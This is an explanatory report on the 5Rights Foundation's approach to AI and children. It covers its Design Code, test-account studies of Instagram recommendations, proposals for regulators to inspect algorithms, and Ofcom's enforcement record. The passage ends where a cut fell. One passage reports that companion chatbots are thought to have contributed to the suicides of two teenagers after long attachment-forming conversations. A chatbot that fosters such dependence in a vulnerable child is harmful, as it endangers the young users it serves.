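# The 5Rights Foundation on AI, algorithmic oversight and children's rights

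## What 5Rights is and how it says AI affects children

The 5Rights Foundation is a British charity that campaigns for digital products and services to be designed with children in mind. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as a crossbench (non-party) peer, founded and chairs it. Kidron made *InRealLife*, a 2013 documentary about teenagers and the internet, and the campaign that followed became a charity in 2018. 5Rights drafts policy, helps write technical standards and commissions research. It also has a joint research centre, Digital Futures for Children, with the London School of Economics.

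Its best-known achievement is the Age Appropriate Design Code, a 2020 UK data-protection code for online services that children are likely to use. Kidron moved the amendment to the Data Protection Act 2018 that required the Information Commissioner, the UK's data-protection regulator, to write the code. Companies had to comply from September 2021. The code requires services to protect children's privacy through design, for instance with high privacy settings by default, whereas earlier practice had mostly left this protection to parents. 5Rights also helped the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child prepare General comment No. 25, the Committee's 2021 guidance on how the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child applies to the digital environment.

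5Rights bases nearly everything on the Convention, a 1989 treaty with 54 articles that defines a child as anyone under 18. Its argument about AI relies mainly on a few of those articles. Article 2 gives the rights to every child without discrimination. Article 3 requires a child's best interests to be "a primary consideration" in decisions that affect the child (the word "a" leaves room for other considerations). Article 12 gives children the right to express their views on matters that affect them and to have adults take those views seriously. Article 16 covers privacy, Article 32 covers economic exploitation, and Article 36 covers other forms of exploitation.

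The Convention binds states, not companies, and General comment No. 25 interprets the treaty but has no enforcement mechanism of its own. When 5Rights argues that a product undermines a child's right to privacy, the legal implication is that a government should have prevented it. Children's rights can also conflict. Children have rights to information, to play and to meet other children, and a service that excludes them to keep them safe may restrict all of these.

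### Five ways a system can affect a child

The charity's fullest statement on AI is 5Rights' *Children & AI Design Code*, a voluntary procedure published in March 2025 for organisations that build, adapt or use AI systems (the AI Code, for short). It applies to any system that "impacts children", and a system does so if it meets any one of five conditions:

- Children's data helped to train it. An example is an image generator that learned from photographs of children.
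- It shapes a service that children use. Software that decides when to send notifications affects what time of day children open an app, how often they do so and how long they stay.
- Children are likely to come into contact with it, directly or indirectly. One child types a query into a search engine, and another walks through a space that a surveillance system monitors.
- Its outputs are likely to affect children, as when health software picks out the high-risk groups for a national vaccination scheme.
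- It influences decisions that adults make about children. A school might use an assessment tool to predict pupils' academic potential.

An AI system can affect children who don't use it. The child in the training photographs and the child whom the vaccination software overlooked may never learn that the system exists. Including these children is a departure from the Age Appropriate Design Code, which places duties on services that children are likely to use.

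The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows how an algorithm can harm children who don't use it. 5Rights cited the case in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2025), its written evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Dutch authorities used an algorithm to look for fraud among parents and carers who claimed the benefit. The resulting debts pushed tens of thousands of families, many of them on low incomes or from ethnic minorities, into poverty, and some children went into foster care. A rule limited to services used by children would not have covered this system.

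The five conditions could cover nearly every AI system. Any large model trained on the open web will have been trained on pictures of children and facts about them, so the first condition alone covers the leading chatbots. 5Rights accepts this breadth and then matches safeguards to the level of risk. In its example, a large company whose chatbot handles parcel deliveries may conclude that children face little or no risk and that it needs no new safeguards. The company must still assess the risk before reaching that conclusion. Even an organisation that decides its system does not affect children has to record the decision.

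### Five classes of risk

5Rights sorts the risks into unfairness, harmful content and activity, privacy, security, and what it calls capture. The evidence behind them is uneven.

Unfairness means a wrong decision, whether caused by discrimination or inaccuracy. One form of inaccuracy specific to children is that a system may assume they are adults. In the best-known British case, an algorithm used in place of cancelled exams in 2020 set 39.1% of A-level grades in England below teachers' estimates. Some of those estimates were surely generous, so the lowered grades were not necessarily all wrong. 5Rights reports that the algorithm favoured private schools and harmed disadvantaged areas most. It was a fairly simple statistical procedure, which many engineers would hesitate to call AI.

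On child protection, 5Rights cites 2020 research on machine-learning models meant to identify children at risk. On average, six out of ten children the models flagged were not at risk, and the models missed four out of five children who were. A social worker who relied on such a model would investigate many families unnecessarily and overlook most of the children who needed help. The research measured how well the models predict risk, and 5Rights does not connect the findings to any particular child whom a council failed.

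Harmful content and activity covers two rather different things. One is synthetic material that people use to abuse, humiliate or bully children. 5Rights cites a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child sexual abuse material online, that AI-generated child sexual abuse material rose 400% in the first half of 2025. 5Rights doesn't give the starting number. The other is the recommender system, the software that chooses which posts, accounts or products a user sees. 5Rights stresses the "dosage" of content, or how much of it a child sees and how often. It adds that recommender systems affect which strangers can find a child and send friend requests.

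The privacy concern is that companies collect children's data and use it to predict or steer what they think and do. Researchers at Digital Futures for Children audited five cases of generative AI in UK education. They reported that one product, Magic School AI, enabled cookies that tracked users as young as 12 for advertisers of pornography sites. The finding is specific enough to check, though it comes from a centre that 5Rights co-runs. The entry on security is less detailed and contains no figures. It lists technical weaknesses such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, and adds that children have less experience of spotting phishing or deepfakes.

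Capture is the least familiar of the five terms. It refers to design that holds a child's attention, and also to the attachments that children form with machines. 5Rights argues that childhood is when people learn how to form relationships, so a chatbot that displaces friends and family could have effects that last into adulthood. (The boundary with the other classes is loose: notifications that pull a child back to the phone appear under harmful content and activity.)

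The most serious cases involve suicide. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a character on the chatbot service Character.AI. Adam Raine, aged 16, died by suicide in 2025 after discussing it for months with ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork. 5Rights writes only that companion chatbots are thought to have contributed to such deaths. It is right to be cautious, because the cause of any one suicide is hard to isolate. Two deaths are reason enough to examine a product closely, but too few to show how common the danger is.

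5Rights mentions loss of human control, malicious attacks and job displacement, and notes that people often call these "existential risks". It then turns to the "more quotidian risks" that children face now or soon will. In the preface, Kidron argues that talk of miracles and annihilation has obscured these ordinary problems. Her argument gives no reason to think the everyday risks are larger, and 5Rights does not claim that they are. The focus on everyday risks is sensible for a document addressed to product teams, because a team can fix a biased grading tool but can do little about humanity losing control of AI.

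### The evidence from test accounts

Much of what 5Rights argues about recommender systems goes back to *Pathways* (2021), a study that the research agency Revealing Reality carried out for the charity. It predates ChatGPT and concerns social media. The researchers interviewed nine people who build digital products and 21 young people aged 12 to 18, then set up social media accounts that imitated some of the young people.

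The designers described three commercial goals: more time on the service, more people using it, and more posting and interaction. "Companies make their money from attention," one strategy director told the researchers. "Reducing attention will reduce revenue." The young people's complaints closely matched those goals. They stayed online longer than they wanted to, adult strangers contacted them, and they felt pressure to perform for likes. The match suggests a link, but these young people were not a representative group. Eight of the 21 short biographies mention autism, anxiety, an eating disorder or poor mental health.

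The research relies mostly on test accounts, which the researchers called avatars. Each account gave the true age of the child it was based on. In the first phase, a researcher spent five minutes a day just scrolling through recommended posts. In the second, the account followed 400 of the profiles that the child followed, excluding private individuals, and the researcher liked and followed things at random. In the third, the researcher liked the kind of material the child had described, such as posts about weight loss or sexualised pictures. In the fourth, the researcher searched for that kind of material by name.

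All ten Instagram accounts received direct messages from profiles they did not follow. Strangers added six of them, including all four of the boys' accounts, to group chats that contained links to paid pornography or pornographic dating sites. Recommendations began with landscapes and architecture, then shifted towards whatever the account engaged with. One account, registered to a 17-year-old, liked a single post about diets and followed a single weight-loss page, and Instagram then showed it more weight-loss material. The researchers repeated the steps with an account registered to a 15-year-old and got much the same result. A third account, registered to a 13-year-old, could search for posts about depression while Instagram showed it adverts for a sweetshop and a games console.

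So Instagram appeared to know the age of its user when it sold advertising. Answering questions after the launch, 5Rights said that the researchers had also run adult accounts as a control, and that paid adverts were the only notable difference between what adults and children received. This is the study's most telling result because it comes from a comparison, and it suggests that the company used a child's age to choose adverts but largely disregarded it when recommending content. However, the researchers used so few accounts that they could have missed other differences.

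Accounts like these can show what a service will deliver to a user with a given age and history, but not how many children receive the same things. The ten accounts were modelled on interviewees and are not a representative sample of the country's children, and in the last two phases the researchers picked the troubling material themselves. The accounts also can't show whether the material causes harm, since no child saw it. For ethical reasons, the researchers never used them to follow other children's private profiles or reply to messages, so the accounts lacked the contact with friends that makes up much of a teenager's social media use.

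5Rights concedes part of this, calling the results "emblematic" of a child's experience, not an exact recreation. Kidron is less careful in the preface, writing that a child need only hover over a video to receive a flood of similar ones. None of the study's four phases tested hovering on its own. Kidron also concludes that designers' choices "are harming children". Some of the young people did blame social media for their troubles, and their accounts should be taken seriously, but a study designed this way cannot separate the product's effect from that of everything else in their lives.

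Revealing Reality repeated part of the exercise in 2022 with accounts based on ten children aged 10 to 16. 5Rights' *Just One Click* (2026) includes an account modelled on an 11-year-old in Derby, to which Instagram recommended pictures of knives with a caption about self-harm. The finding is slightly awkward for 5Rights because the problem persisted after its flagship reform, the Age Appropriate Design Code, came into force.

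The same agency also ran 15 accounts based on five real children for *Avatar Methodology*, a pilot study for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator. The children supplied five minutes of screen recording as well as interviews, which gave the researchers a more reliable basis for imitating them than memory alone.

### Children and chatbots

Chatbots have since become common among British children. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), released on 24 November, reports that children are more likely to use them than adults, about two thirds of whom do. The survey, conducted in August and September, covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), an article by the online-safety education group Children of the Digital Age. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot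 in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the 81% figure for ages 11 to 17 only, so it is unclear whether the figure includes primary-school children.

Of the children who use chatbots, 35% use them daily, 53% use them for schoolwork, and 9% use them for company or to have someone to talk to. Ofcom featured companionship prominently in its announcement, but on these figures it is a minority use. If the 81% figure applies to the whole age range, about 7% of children online have used a chatbot for company.

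It is also unclear whether the habit is growing. In Ofcom research from earlier in 2026, reported by the technology news site DIGIT, 11% of 8- to 17-year-olds said they used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", and only 56% said they used AI at all. The gap between 56% and 81% does not show a surge over a few months, because the first figure concerns "AI" and the second chatbots, and many children in the earlier research did not seem to distinguish between different AI tools.

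Neither survey measured harm. Ofcom's *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions published with the November survey, covers the possible harm, which is close to what 5Rights means by capture. As Children of the Digital Age explains, the risks under discussion go beyond individual harmful messages. A chatbot seems attentive, adapts to earlier conversations and offers reassurance, and a child might gradually come to rely on it to settle every quarrel with a friend. A test account that scrolls for six minutes a day would not detect this. Researchers would need to follow real children's long conversations with chatbots, and they have not yet established how often such reliance develops or how it affects a child.

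## How regulators would inspect algorithms

Test accounts show what a service delivers to a child, but an investigator needs access to the company's staff, documents, code and data to find out why. In *Shedding light on AI* (2022), 5Rights argues that regulators should have this access and a legal obligation to use it. The short paper centres on a four-step model that Rebekah Tromble, a media scholar at George Washington University, developed for inspecting an algorithm.

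The steps cover the algorithm's design goals, its data inputs, the choice and running of its model, and its outcomes. 5Rights intends them for health and education as well as social media, and for individual features such as advertising or content moderation. The regulator would compare its findings with the Convention and with UK law, including data protection law, the Equality Act 2010 and the Children Act 1989. The Convention does not bind companies, so the regulator would have to find a breach of domestic law to penalise one.

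The steps follow the order in which a company builds a system. 5Rights expects regulators to notice most harm at the fourth step, once the system is running, and then to use the other three to work out the cause.

### Friend suggestions, step by step

*Shedding light on AI* has no worked example, but the AI Code contains a hypothetical case that fits the model well. In it, a social media service wants users to accept more of its suggestions about whom to follow or befriend.

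The regulator starts with the design goals. It asks what problem the designers set out to solve, what result they wanted, who had a say and how the goals changed over time. It interviews the people involved and reads product documents, emails and meeting notes. In this case, it would learn that the company wants users to accept more suggestions so that it can collect more data for advertising profiles, keep them on the platform longer and sell more paid filters and effects. It would also learn that the team put off thinking about children's safety until development had begun. The emails might show whether anyone had warned about the risk earlier.

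The questions about data inputs are more technical. The regulator asks which variables the designers wanted, which they got, and where they settled for a proxy. It also asks which datasets they used to build, train and test the system, and which they rejected. At this stage it can examine code and samples of data as well as documents. In this case the system uses records of what people watch and react to, including records from children's accounts, and the company knows little for certain about its users' ages. So even before looking at the model, the regulator would know that the system could not reliably treat a 13-year-old differently from an adult, whatever its instructions.

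Next comes the model itself. The regulator asks which mathematical model the company chose and why, what assumptions it contains, what it optimises, how it weights each variable, and when the team tested or changed it. It can also run its own experiments on real or invented data, including on the live platform. In the AI Code's example, the model favours accounts that:

- post content similar to what the user watches in sessions of an hour or more;
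- post content similar to what the user has engaged with, even negatively;
- use paid filters and effects;
- are the most likely to accept a follow request.

Suppose a 13-year-old spends an hour watching videos about a game. A classmate who never posts scores badly on the first two instructions. An adult stranger who posts about the game every day scores well on both, and better still after buying a filter. An adult looking for children to talk to will probably accept any child's request, which satisfies the last instruction too. In this way, an engagement goal leads to contact between children and adult strangers, whom the instructions neither mention nor exclude. A regulator could test this by setting up artificial accounts with known ages and counting the suggestions that pair a child with an adult, then removing one instruction at a time and counting again.

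The last step separates outputs (the suggestions) from outcomes (what happens to people as a result). 5Rights asks regulators to look at outcomes from three points of view, which is why it wants them to employ social scientists as well as computer scientists.

The regulator examines which results the company measures, who can order a change, and whether the company has ever changed an algorithm because of harm. If a team measures success by accepted suggestions, it will count a child following a stranger as a success. The regulator also runs surveys, interviews and controlled experiments to find out whether users know an algorithm is involved, what they expect of it, and whether it manipulates them or exploits a weakness. A child might reasonably assume that a suggested "friend" is someone a real friend knows. To assess the effect on society, the regulator asks who gains, who loses, and whether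 a remedy would harm somebody else. Removing children from friend suggestions would keep some strangers away, but would also make it harder for an isolated child to find others who share an interest.

The most serious problem in the case study comes from the way the suggestion system interacts with the messaging rules. The service restricts private messages between adults and children, but lifts some of the restrictions once the child follows the adult. A follow is treated as a sign that they know each other, even though the suggestion system leads people to follow strangers. Either feature might look acceptable by itself, so a regulator that examined only the suggestion algorithm could miss the danger. The AI Code proposes exempting children from the usual suggestion logic or excluding them altogether, no longer relying on follows to control messaging, and either improving age checks or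 giving every user the highest level of protection.

Ofcom has dealt with a similar problem more directly. Its codes on illegal content recommend that, by default, services should not suggest children's accounts to other users or suggest other users' accounts to children. In May 2026 Ofcom announced that Snap had agreed to adopt all of its recommended grooming protections for UK children, and that it was still pressing Meta to adopt the one on account suggestions. A regulator that already understands a danger can write a rule without interviewing anyone. Inspection is more useful for finding dangers that nobody outside the company knows about, and for checking whether the company follows the rule.

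### Why 5Rights wants a duty

A regulator with a power to inspect may choose not to use it. 5Rights argues that this discretion is not good enough for children, because they cannot be expected to notice what an automated system is doing to them, let alone challenge it. Many don't know that friend suggestions can come from an algorithm. A regulator that waited for complaints might never examine the systems that children understand least.

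5Rights compares its proposal to a duty on the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. According to 5Rights, the FCA must investigate when a firm or investment scheme appears to have failed to protect consumers, or might seriously damage competition or the financial system. The duty, in Part 5 of the Financial Services Act 2012, applies when a serious failure of regulation may have contributed to the events. The FCA therefore investigates after something has gone wrong, and its own performance is part of the inquiry. The comparison is weaker than it looks because 5Rights wants regulators to examine working systems routinely, which is a much bigger job. 5Rights also makes a closer comparison, to a proposal, current in 2022, for the UK's competition regulator to monitor the conduct of large technology firms.

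5Rights thinks that transparency alone can produce "layers of obfuscation", though publishing information about algorithms would be cheaper than inspecting them. It says decades of research support this, but names none of it. Its reasoning is still plausible. A long technical disclosure does little for a parent, and it changes a product only if someone has the skill to question it and the authority to demand a change. If an inspection shows that a system violates children's rights or systematically disadvantages children, 5Rights wants the regulator to set out mandatory steps for the company.

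Companies often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. 5Rights says regulators should usually resist this argument and, where the secret is genuine, inspect the system in private. Private inspection would protect the company's legitimate interests, but parents and independent researchers would have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

### What inspectors could learn from a large model

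The paper states that scrutiny of this kind is "possible even with machine learning algorithms", but does not explain how. In a conventional program, a person wrote the rule that produces each decision. In machine learning, engineers write the training procedure and choose what to reward, but the system's behaviour depends on numerical weights, often billions of them, that no one wrote. Reading the code would therefore show a regulator what the engineers rewarded, but not everything the model learned.

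This is less of a problem for friend suggestions, because people wrote the four instructions and a regulator could read them. Chatbots are harder to inspect because no line of code determines what one will write to a lonely 14-year-old after three months of conversation, and its engineers may be unable to predict it. A regulator would have to run the system through many long conversations and study the results. The four-step model allows for such experiments but gives little guidance on how to design them, perhaps because 5Rights published it five months before ChatGPT came out.

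Outside tests can reveal a harmful result but not its cause. The test accounts in *Just One Click* could not show which part of Instagram's system had selected the pictures of knives. A regulator with inside access could reproduce a result like that and then look for the cause. Being able to do both is the best argument for the four steps, and it depends on the experiments at least as much as on the interviews.

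Inspections could also give false reassurance. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies that rely on a person to oversee an algorithm's individual decisions. Most research suggested people cannot do this reliably, and Green concluded that such policies can make faulty systems look legitimate. 5Rights proposes inspecting whole systems, so Green's main criticism does not apply. But a company could still advertise a clean inspection long after retraining the model.

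Green's alternative also puts the burden on the government agency, which would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before using it. Under the 5Rights duty, the regulator has to find the problem, often after children have been exposed to it.

### Ofcom's powers and the cost of using them

The Online Safety Act, passed a year after the paper, gave Ofcom much of the access that 5Rights wanted. Ofcom can issue legally binding requests for information, order an audit of a company by an independent expert, and use remote inspection notices to watch algorithms, moderation systems and age checks as they operate.

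Ofcom has been slow to use its more intrusive powers. The Act's child-safety duties took effect in July 2025. In March 2026 Ofcom wrote to Facebook, Instagram, Roblox, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, asking for safer feeds among other things. It announced binding information requests about how feeds work, and warned that the answers would take time to assess because the subject was technical. By late May it was still examining the replies from Meta, TikTok and YouTube, and was only "exploring" audits and remote inspection.

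Those powers would have been useful. Ofcom reported that TikTok and YouTube had committed to no significant changes and said their feeds were already safe for children, which Ofcom's own evidence contradicted. In its response, quoted in Decision Marketing's *Ofcom slams TikTok and YouTube online safety failings*, TikTok listed private accounts for teenagers, a ban on direct messages for under-16s and better age checks, none of which determines what the feed recommends. Ofcom wanted the audits so it could independently check what companies told it, but ten months after the duties began it had not announced one. This is fairly good evidence for the 5Rights view that a power can go unused.

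Ofcom says in its defence that it had to do other things first. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that 450 people had joined the organisation for online safety and that it had spent a year and a half writing codes (*The work of Ofcom*, 2026). Cheshire argued that without a code, Ofcom could not measure what companies did or begin enforcement. 5Rights also wants an agreed standard before inspections start, so it has little reason to object to that order of work, though it could still object to the delay. When the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called Ofcom executives to give evidence in September 2026, it noted that critics had called the regulator's approach "slow" and "reactive".

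5Rights does not estimate what a standing duty would cost. If a full inspection took ten people six months, and Ofcom inspected four systems at each of the six services it wrote to in March, the 24 inspections would take 120 years of staff time, more than a quarter of what 450 people can do in a year. These assumptions are illustrative. Companies also change their systems often enough that Ofcom would soon have to repeat the inspections. By March, Ofcom was also investigating nearly a hundred services, many of them much smaller. A rigid duty could pull staff away from a small site that poses a more urgent danger.

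Parliament could limit the cost by requiring an inspection only when there is evidence of harm, or only for the largest services. The first option would bring back some of the delay that 5Rights objects to. The second seems the better compromise, because it would preserve routine inspection of the services most children use.

Ofcom would also need to be able to act on what it found, and a duty to investigate would not remove the current limits on its power to do so. Oliver Griffiths, its director for online safety, described these limits to the Lords committee in a follow-up letter, *Online Safety Act* (2026). Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a company's business only while the company is breaking its duties, and an interim order requires nearly as much evidence as a full one. Griffiths suggested that the committee consider letting Ofcom order urgent interim action itself.

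### Exposure to harmful content after nine months

In October 2026 Ofcom published its first statutory *Report on content harmful to children*. The report found no significant change in the share of children who encountered harmful content during the first nine months of the child-safety duties, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). It also found no new evidence that the effects on children had become more or less severe.

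Ofcom reported in May that about 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content in a four-week period. Of those children, 35% recalled seeing it while scrolling their feed. Our Safer Schools (2026), an online-safety service for schools, puts the share who had searched for it at 1%. The fieldwork took place in November and December 2025, as STV News reported in *Some big tech 'still failing to take action on children's safety'*, so companies had had only about four months to respond to the new duties.

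Before the duties began, Revealing Reality (2025) found that 37% of 1,897 pupils aged 13 to 17 had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the past week. The Molly Rose Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention charity, reported that the figure was still over a third in April and May 2026. Those months fall after the period Ofcom covered, which makes it less likely that Ofcom simply measured too early.

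Even so, the October finding measures how many children saw harmful content, not how much each child saw. A child who used to see fifty posts about self-harm in a month and now sees five would be counted both times. Companies could therefore have cut or increased the "dosage" that worries 5Rights without changing the figure. There is also no comparison group of British children living without the Act. Ofcom identified personalised feeds as a common route to harmful content, but it did not establish that they were the reason exposure stayed level.

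On 3 November 2026 the Communications and Digital Committee asked four people who had helped to shape the Act what had gone wrong. Jeremy Wright, a former culture secretary, suggested that online harms were multiplying and that regulation might be keeping pace with them. This is possible, but there is little support for it in the figures. According to Our Safer Schools, exposure to suicide and self-harm content, which is not a new category, had stayed level or increased. Wright also said that the Act allowed Ofcom to do more than it was prepared to do.

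Lorna Woods, an emeritus professor of internet law who helped devise the Act's approach, thought Ofcom had concentrated on measures the Act specifically mentions, such as removing content and verifying ages. Woods added that the regime was hard to judge because the codes had arrived late and enforcement had barely begun. Damian Collins, who chaired Parliament's scrutiny of the draft bill, argued that the law requires platforms to look for illegal content proactively, and that Ofcom had misread it in telling the committee that they have no such obligation. That dispute has less bearing on the exposure figures, because much of the content that harms children is legal.

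People who built the Act could be expected to blame its implementation, and both Wright and Woods acknowledged a possible bias. Kidron, the fourth witness, also discussed the problem that month in the Hansard Society podcast *Beeban Kidron on how Parliament regulates Big Tech*. She asked how Parliament can ensure that regulators deliver what the law was meant to achieve.

Woods's explanation best supports the case for a duty to investigate. If Ofcom does what the Act explicitly states and neglects what it only implies, an explicit duty to inspect would probably lead to more inspections. It is less clear that they would reduce children's exposure to harmful content. Ofcom already considers feeds the main route to such content and has told the companies so. An inspection might give it the evidence to force a change, if it was then willing to take enforcement action.

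## How the Children & AI Design Code works

With the AI Code, 5Rights tries to get companies to find problems before an inspector does, while the design is still easy to change. Inspectors usually arrive after a company has built its system. The stages on intentions and data draw on the 2022 model for regulators, but the company's own staff answer the questions.

Kidron launched the AI Code in Berlin on 18 March 2025. Alexandra Evans drafted much of it for the 5Rights Foundation, with contributions from academics, a human rights barrister, a former UK deputy information commissioner, staff of the engineering standards body IEEE and the charity's youth ambassadors. None of the named contributors lists an affiliation with a company that builds leading AI models, but other contributors chose to remain anonymous.

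The AI Code is for public and private organisations of any size. Buyers can also use it to question suppliers, and auditors can use it as a standard. The text often uses the word "must", and 5Rights tells companies not to adopt only the parts they like, but adoption is voluntary and nobody enforces it. In its launch statement, *Reclaiming AI for the next generation* (2025), 5Rights called on lawmakers and regulators to write the Code's provisions into AI legislation and regulation.

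### Nine criteria without numbers

The AI Code requires a system to be developmentally appropriate, lawful, safe, fair, reliable, transparent and accountable, to provide redress, and to uphold children's rights. "Developmentally appropriate" means suited to children's abilities and vulnerabilities at different ages. 5Rights warns against assuming that the youngest are always in the most danger, since a 15-year-old uses more services than a five-year-old and has less supervision. "Accountable" means that an auditor could trace each decision, and who was responsible for it, from start to finish.

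None of the criteria sets a numerical threshold, such as a maximum error rate for a tool that predicts grades. 5Rights reasons that AI products vary widely in scale and purpose, so it prescribes actions and leaves the judgement to the people who carry them out, who must have the right skills and authority. For example, a company with tens of millions of 16-year-old users may need to do more for the less mature ones than a company with only a few.

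Without numerical thresholds, two honest teams could reach opposite conclusions about the same product, and a dishonest team could defend almost anything. A single threshold for both a vaccination tool and a video feed would make little sense, but thresholds for particular kinds of product would reduce the problem. 5Rights expects design norms to emerge as more organisations use the AI Code, but these won't be much help to the first organisations that use it.

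### Preparation and the Senior Accountable Leader

The nine stages run from planning an AI system to retiring it, although a team can start at any stage and return to earlier ones. In the preparation stage, the organisation decides who will make which decisions, draws up a plan, estimates the money, time and people it needs, and assembles a team. 5Rights describes twelve roles, including those for experts in child development, testing, privacy and security. One person may fill several roles, and outside consultants may fill some.

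In 5Rights' example, a company wants to review its foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other firms build products on. The team has a project manager, a safety engineer, a data scientist, a privacy lawyer and someone from product policy. Nobody on the team specialises in child development or in research with children. The head of compliance is in charge, and the top executives are not involved.

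The AI Code requires every project to have a Senior Accountable Leader, a member of the executive leadership with a clear reporting line to the chief executive. This person makes the day-to-day decisions, settles disagreements in the team, signs the launch report and answers to regulators and customers for the result. The leader must also argue for changes that conflict with the company's commercial strategy. The role makes it harder for executives to claim later that nobody told them about a risk. But the leader's pay and career may well depend on that strategy, and the AI Code does not specifically protect a leader who loses the argument.

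### Intentions: the school attendance fob

In the intentions stage, the team writes down what the system is for, precisely enough to reveal the risks. If a filter is meant to show users how they would look after plastic surgery, the team should say so rather than just write "photo filters". The team also considers whether a simpler technology would be enough.

It then goes through a loop that recurs in the stages that follow:

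1. Assess the plan against each criterion and give each a level of risk.
2. Revise whatever falls short.
3. Test the revised plan.
4. Record the process, including any risks the team decided not to act on.
5. Obtain written approval from the executives.

5Rights illustrates this stage with a hypothetical government department that wants to automate pupil registration nationwide. The stated purpose is to spare teachers from taking the register twice a day. Every child would carry a fob at all times, and sensors around the school would track it.

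Questioning reveals that the department also wants to catch pupils who are out of class without permission and predict who will attend poorly or get into trouble. It would use the data to plan support for special educational needs, decide which children to refer to social services, and predict each pupil's academic results.

The team must rewrite the statement of intentions to cover all these uses before it can assess the system against the criteria. Continuous tracking may also intrude on privacy more than the benefit justifies. For each use that remains, the department must consider whether it could get the same result less intrusively. The predictions may fail on fairness and reliability, since it is unclear how well a child's location and attendance predict future grades or behaviour. A pupil who misses lessons to care for a parent can have the same record as one who skips them to play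 football. 5Rights suggests taking expert advice and considering whether to drop the predictions.

The case study ends there, without a final decision. If the department dropped the predictions and the tracking, it would be left with an electronic register that a teacher could fill in on a tablet. The questions are useful because they separate a modest request from a surveillance system. But the department that wants the system also decides whether its own answers are good enough.

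### Data, development and launch

In the data stage, the team audits its sources and checks that the data are complete, balanced, unbiased, accurate, traceable and lawful. An app that writes training programmes for young footballers, for instance, needs data on what children can do at different ages, or it may push the youngest too hard. The team then repeats the same loop, which ends with executive approval.

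This is difficult for anyone who builds on a foundation model, because the supplier may not reveal what went into it. 5Rights acknowledges this and allows a developer to use data if the developer can audit the supply chain or trust the supplier's assurances. It also provides questions to ask, such as whether the supplier considered the children whose data trained the model. Where assurance is weaker, the developer must test more often, moderate more heavily and restrict how others may use the product. The developer may not knowingly use high-risk data and then rely entirely on fixing problems after launch.

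This is a reasonable compromise, but a small developer has to rely on what a much larger supplier tells it. If every supplier refused to answer, a strict reading would rule out most products built on leading models, while a looser one would let a developer accept a general assurance in a contract.

In the development stage, the team examines the instructions that drive the system and what it optimises for. For example, a system that times a pedestrian crossing should allow for a primary school child who walks more slowly than an adult. The friend-suggestion case is another example from this stage. Fixes include protective default settings, age limits on risky features and human intervention in real time. Safety warnings may supplement a safe design but not replace it.

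Oddly, the checklist for this stage ends with the written record and does not mention executive approval. The Senior Accountable Leader will have followed the work, but the other executives may not formally review it until the deployment stage, when changes cost more.

Before deployment, the leader prepares a launch report covering the data, tests, outside advice, remaining risks, emergency plans and any disagreements within the team. The executives approve the launch or send the project back to an earlier stage. In one of 5Rights' examples, a video platform has built a system that aims adverts for cosmetics, weight-loss products and cosmetic surgery at women and girls aged 13 to 30, particularly those who watch videos on depressing themes. The verdict is that the project "as scoped is not viable".

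In practice, the company would reach that verdict about its own product. 5Rights writes that its questions lead to responsible innovation if companies answer them "directly and in good faith", and a company that planned to target unhappy teenagers might not answer them that way. The AI Code offers some protection against this. Staff must record their dissent, independent experts may run the tests, and monitoring of high-risk systems must include independent assessment.

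However, publishing the launch review is only "best practice". A company may leave out commercially sensitive material as long as the omission does not hide a failure to meet the criteria, and the company itself decides whether the omission does so. The records would be much more useful to a regulator with the power to demand them, such as Ofcom, which could compare what the team knew before launch with what happened afterwards.

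### After launch

Monitoring requires a plan, staff to carry it out, a log of incidents and a way for people to take control. In 5Rights' example, a leisure centre wants AI to decide when swimmers may enter its waterslides, so it can spend less on lifeguards. It has tested the system for four months from October, when the slides are quieter than in summer, and has no plan for training staff. 5Rights recommends having a trained person on every shift and testing the system further once visitor numbers rise.

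Lifeguards would watch the slides for the first 15 minutes after opening and again every three hours, and could override the system at any time. 5Rights describes this as proportionate, at least at first glance. It seems too little for a place where a child can get into trouble within seconds. This disagreement is possible because the criteria have no numbers and so leave much to judgement.

In the transparency stage, children help the organisation work out how to explain the system to the people it affects. Outsiders should be able to judge whether the system is suitable for children. Publishing huge amounts of data that only specialists can interpret does not count as transparency.

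The example for this stage is a general chatbot for research and drafting, which its developer expects children to use for homework. In its evidence to Parliament, 5Rights cited a National Literacy Trust finding that 45.6% of 13- to 18-year-olds use generative AI for schoolwork at least weekly. Unlike the fob, the chatbot has no hidden purpose. Between 85% and 99% of its answers are accurate, but the developer has no plans to warn pupils about errors. The developer also hasn't found out which tasks would break exam boards' rules on cheating, and it moderates only illegal content, so a child could still come across material about self-harm.

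5Rights proposes that the developer improve accuracy, show a visible warning with every answer, and add warnings about errors and cheating when a question looks like schoolwork. The developer must also review all the harms a child might encounter, or else restrict some or all of the service by age. The review is the most important change, because a pupil who sees the same warning under every answer will probably stop reading it, and 5Rights sets no target for accuracy.

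The redress stage gives children a way to complain about what an AI system does, such as predicting a grade or selecting adverts. They must be able to complain without a parent's permission, and adults must be able to report a problem without an account. Otherwise, a child whose doctored photograph was circulating at school might have to join the service that produced it to complain. The organisation must tell the child what it decided and, if the complaint reveals a wider fault, fix it for everyone.

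Before launching an AI system, the team plans for its retirement by setting the conditions for switching it off, preparing for an emergency shutdown and assessing how children would be affected. A tool that designs chemotherapy for children with leukaemia becomes dangerous when the standard treatment changes, so its operator must withdraw it urgently and tell everyone in the supply chain. Withdrawing a learning app is less urgent, and its users need time to finish their courses or move to another service.

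### No lower bar for small firms

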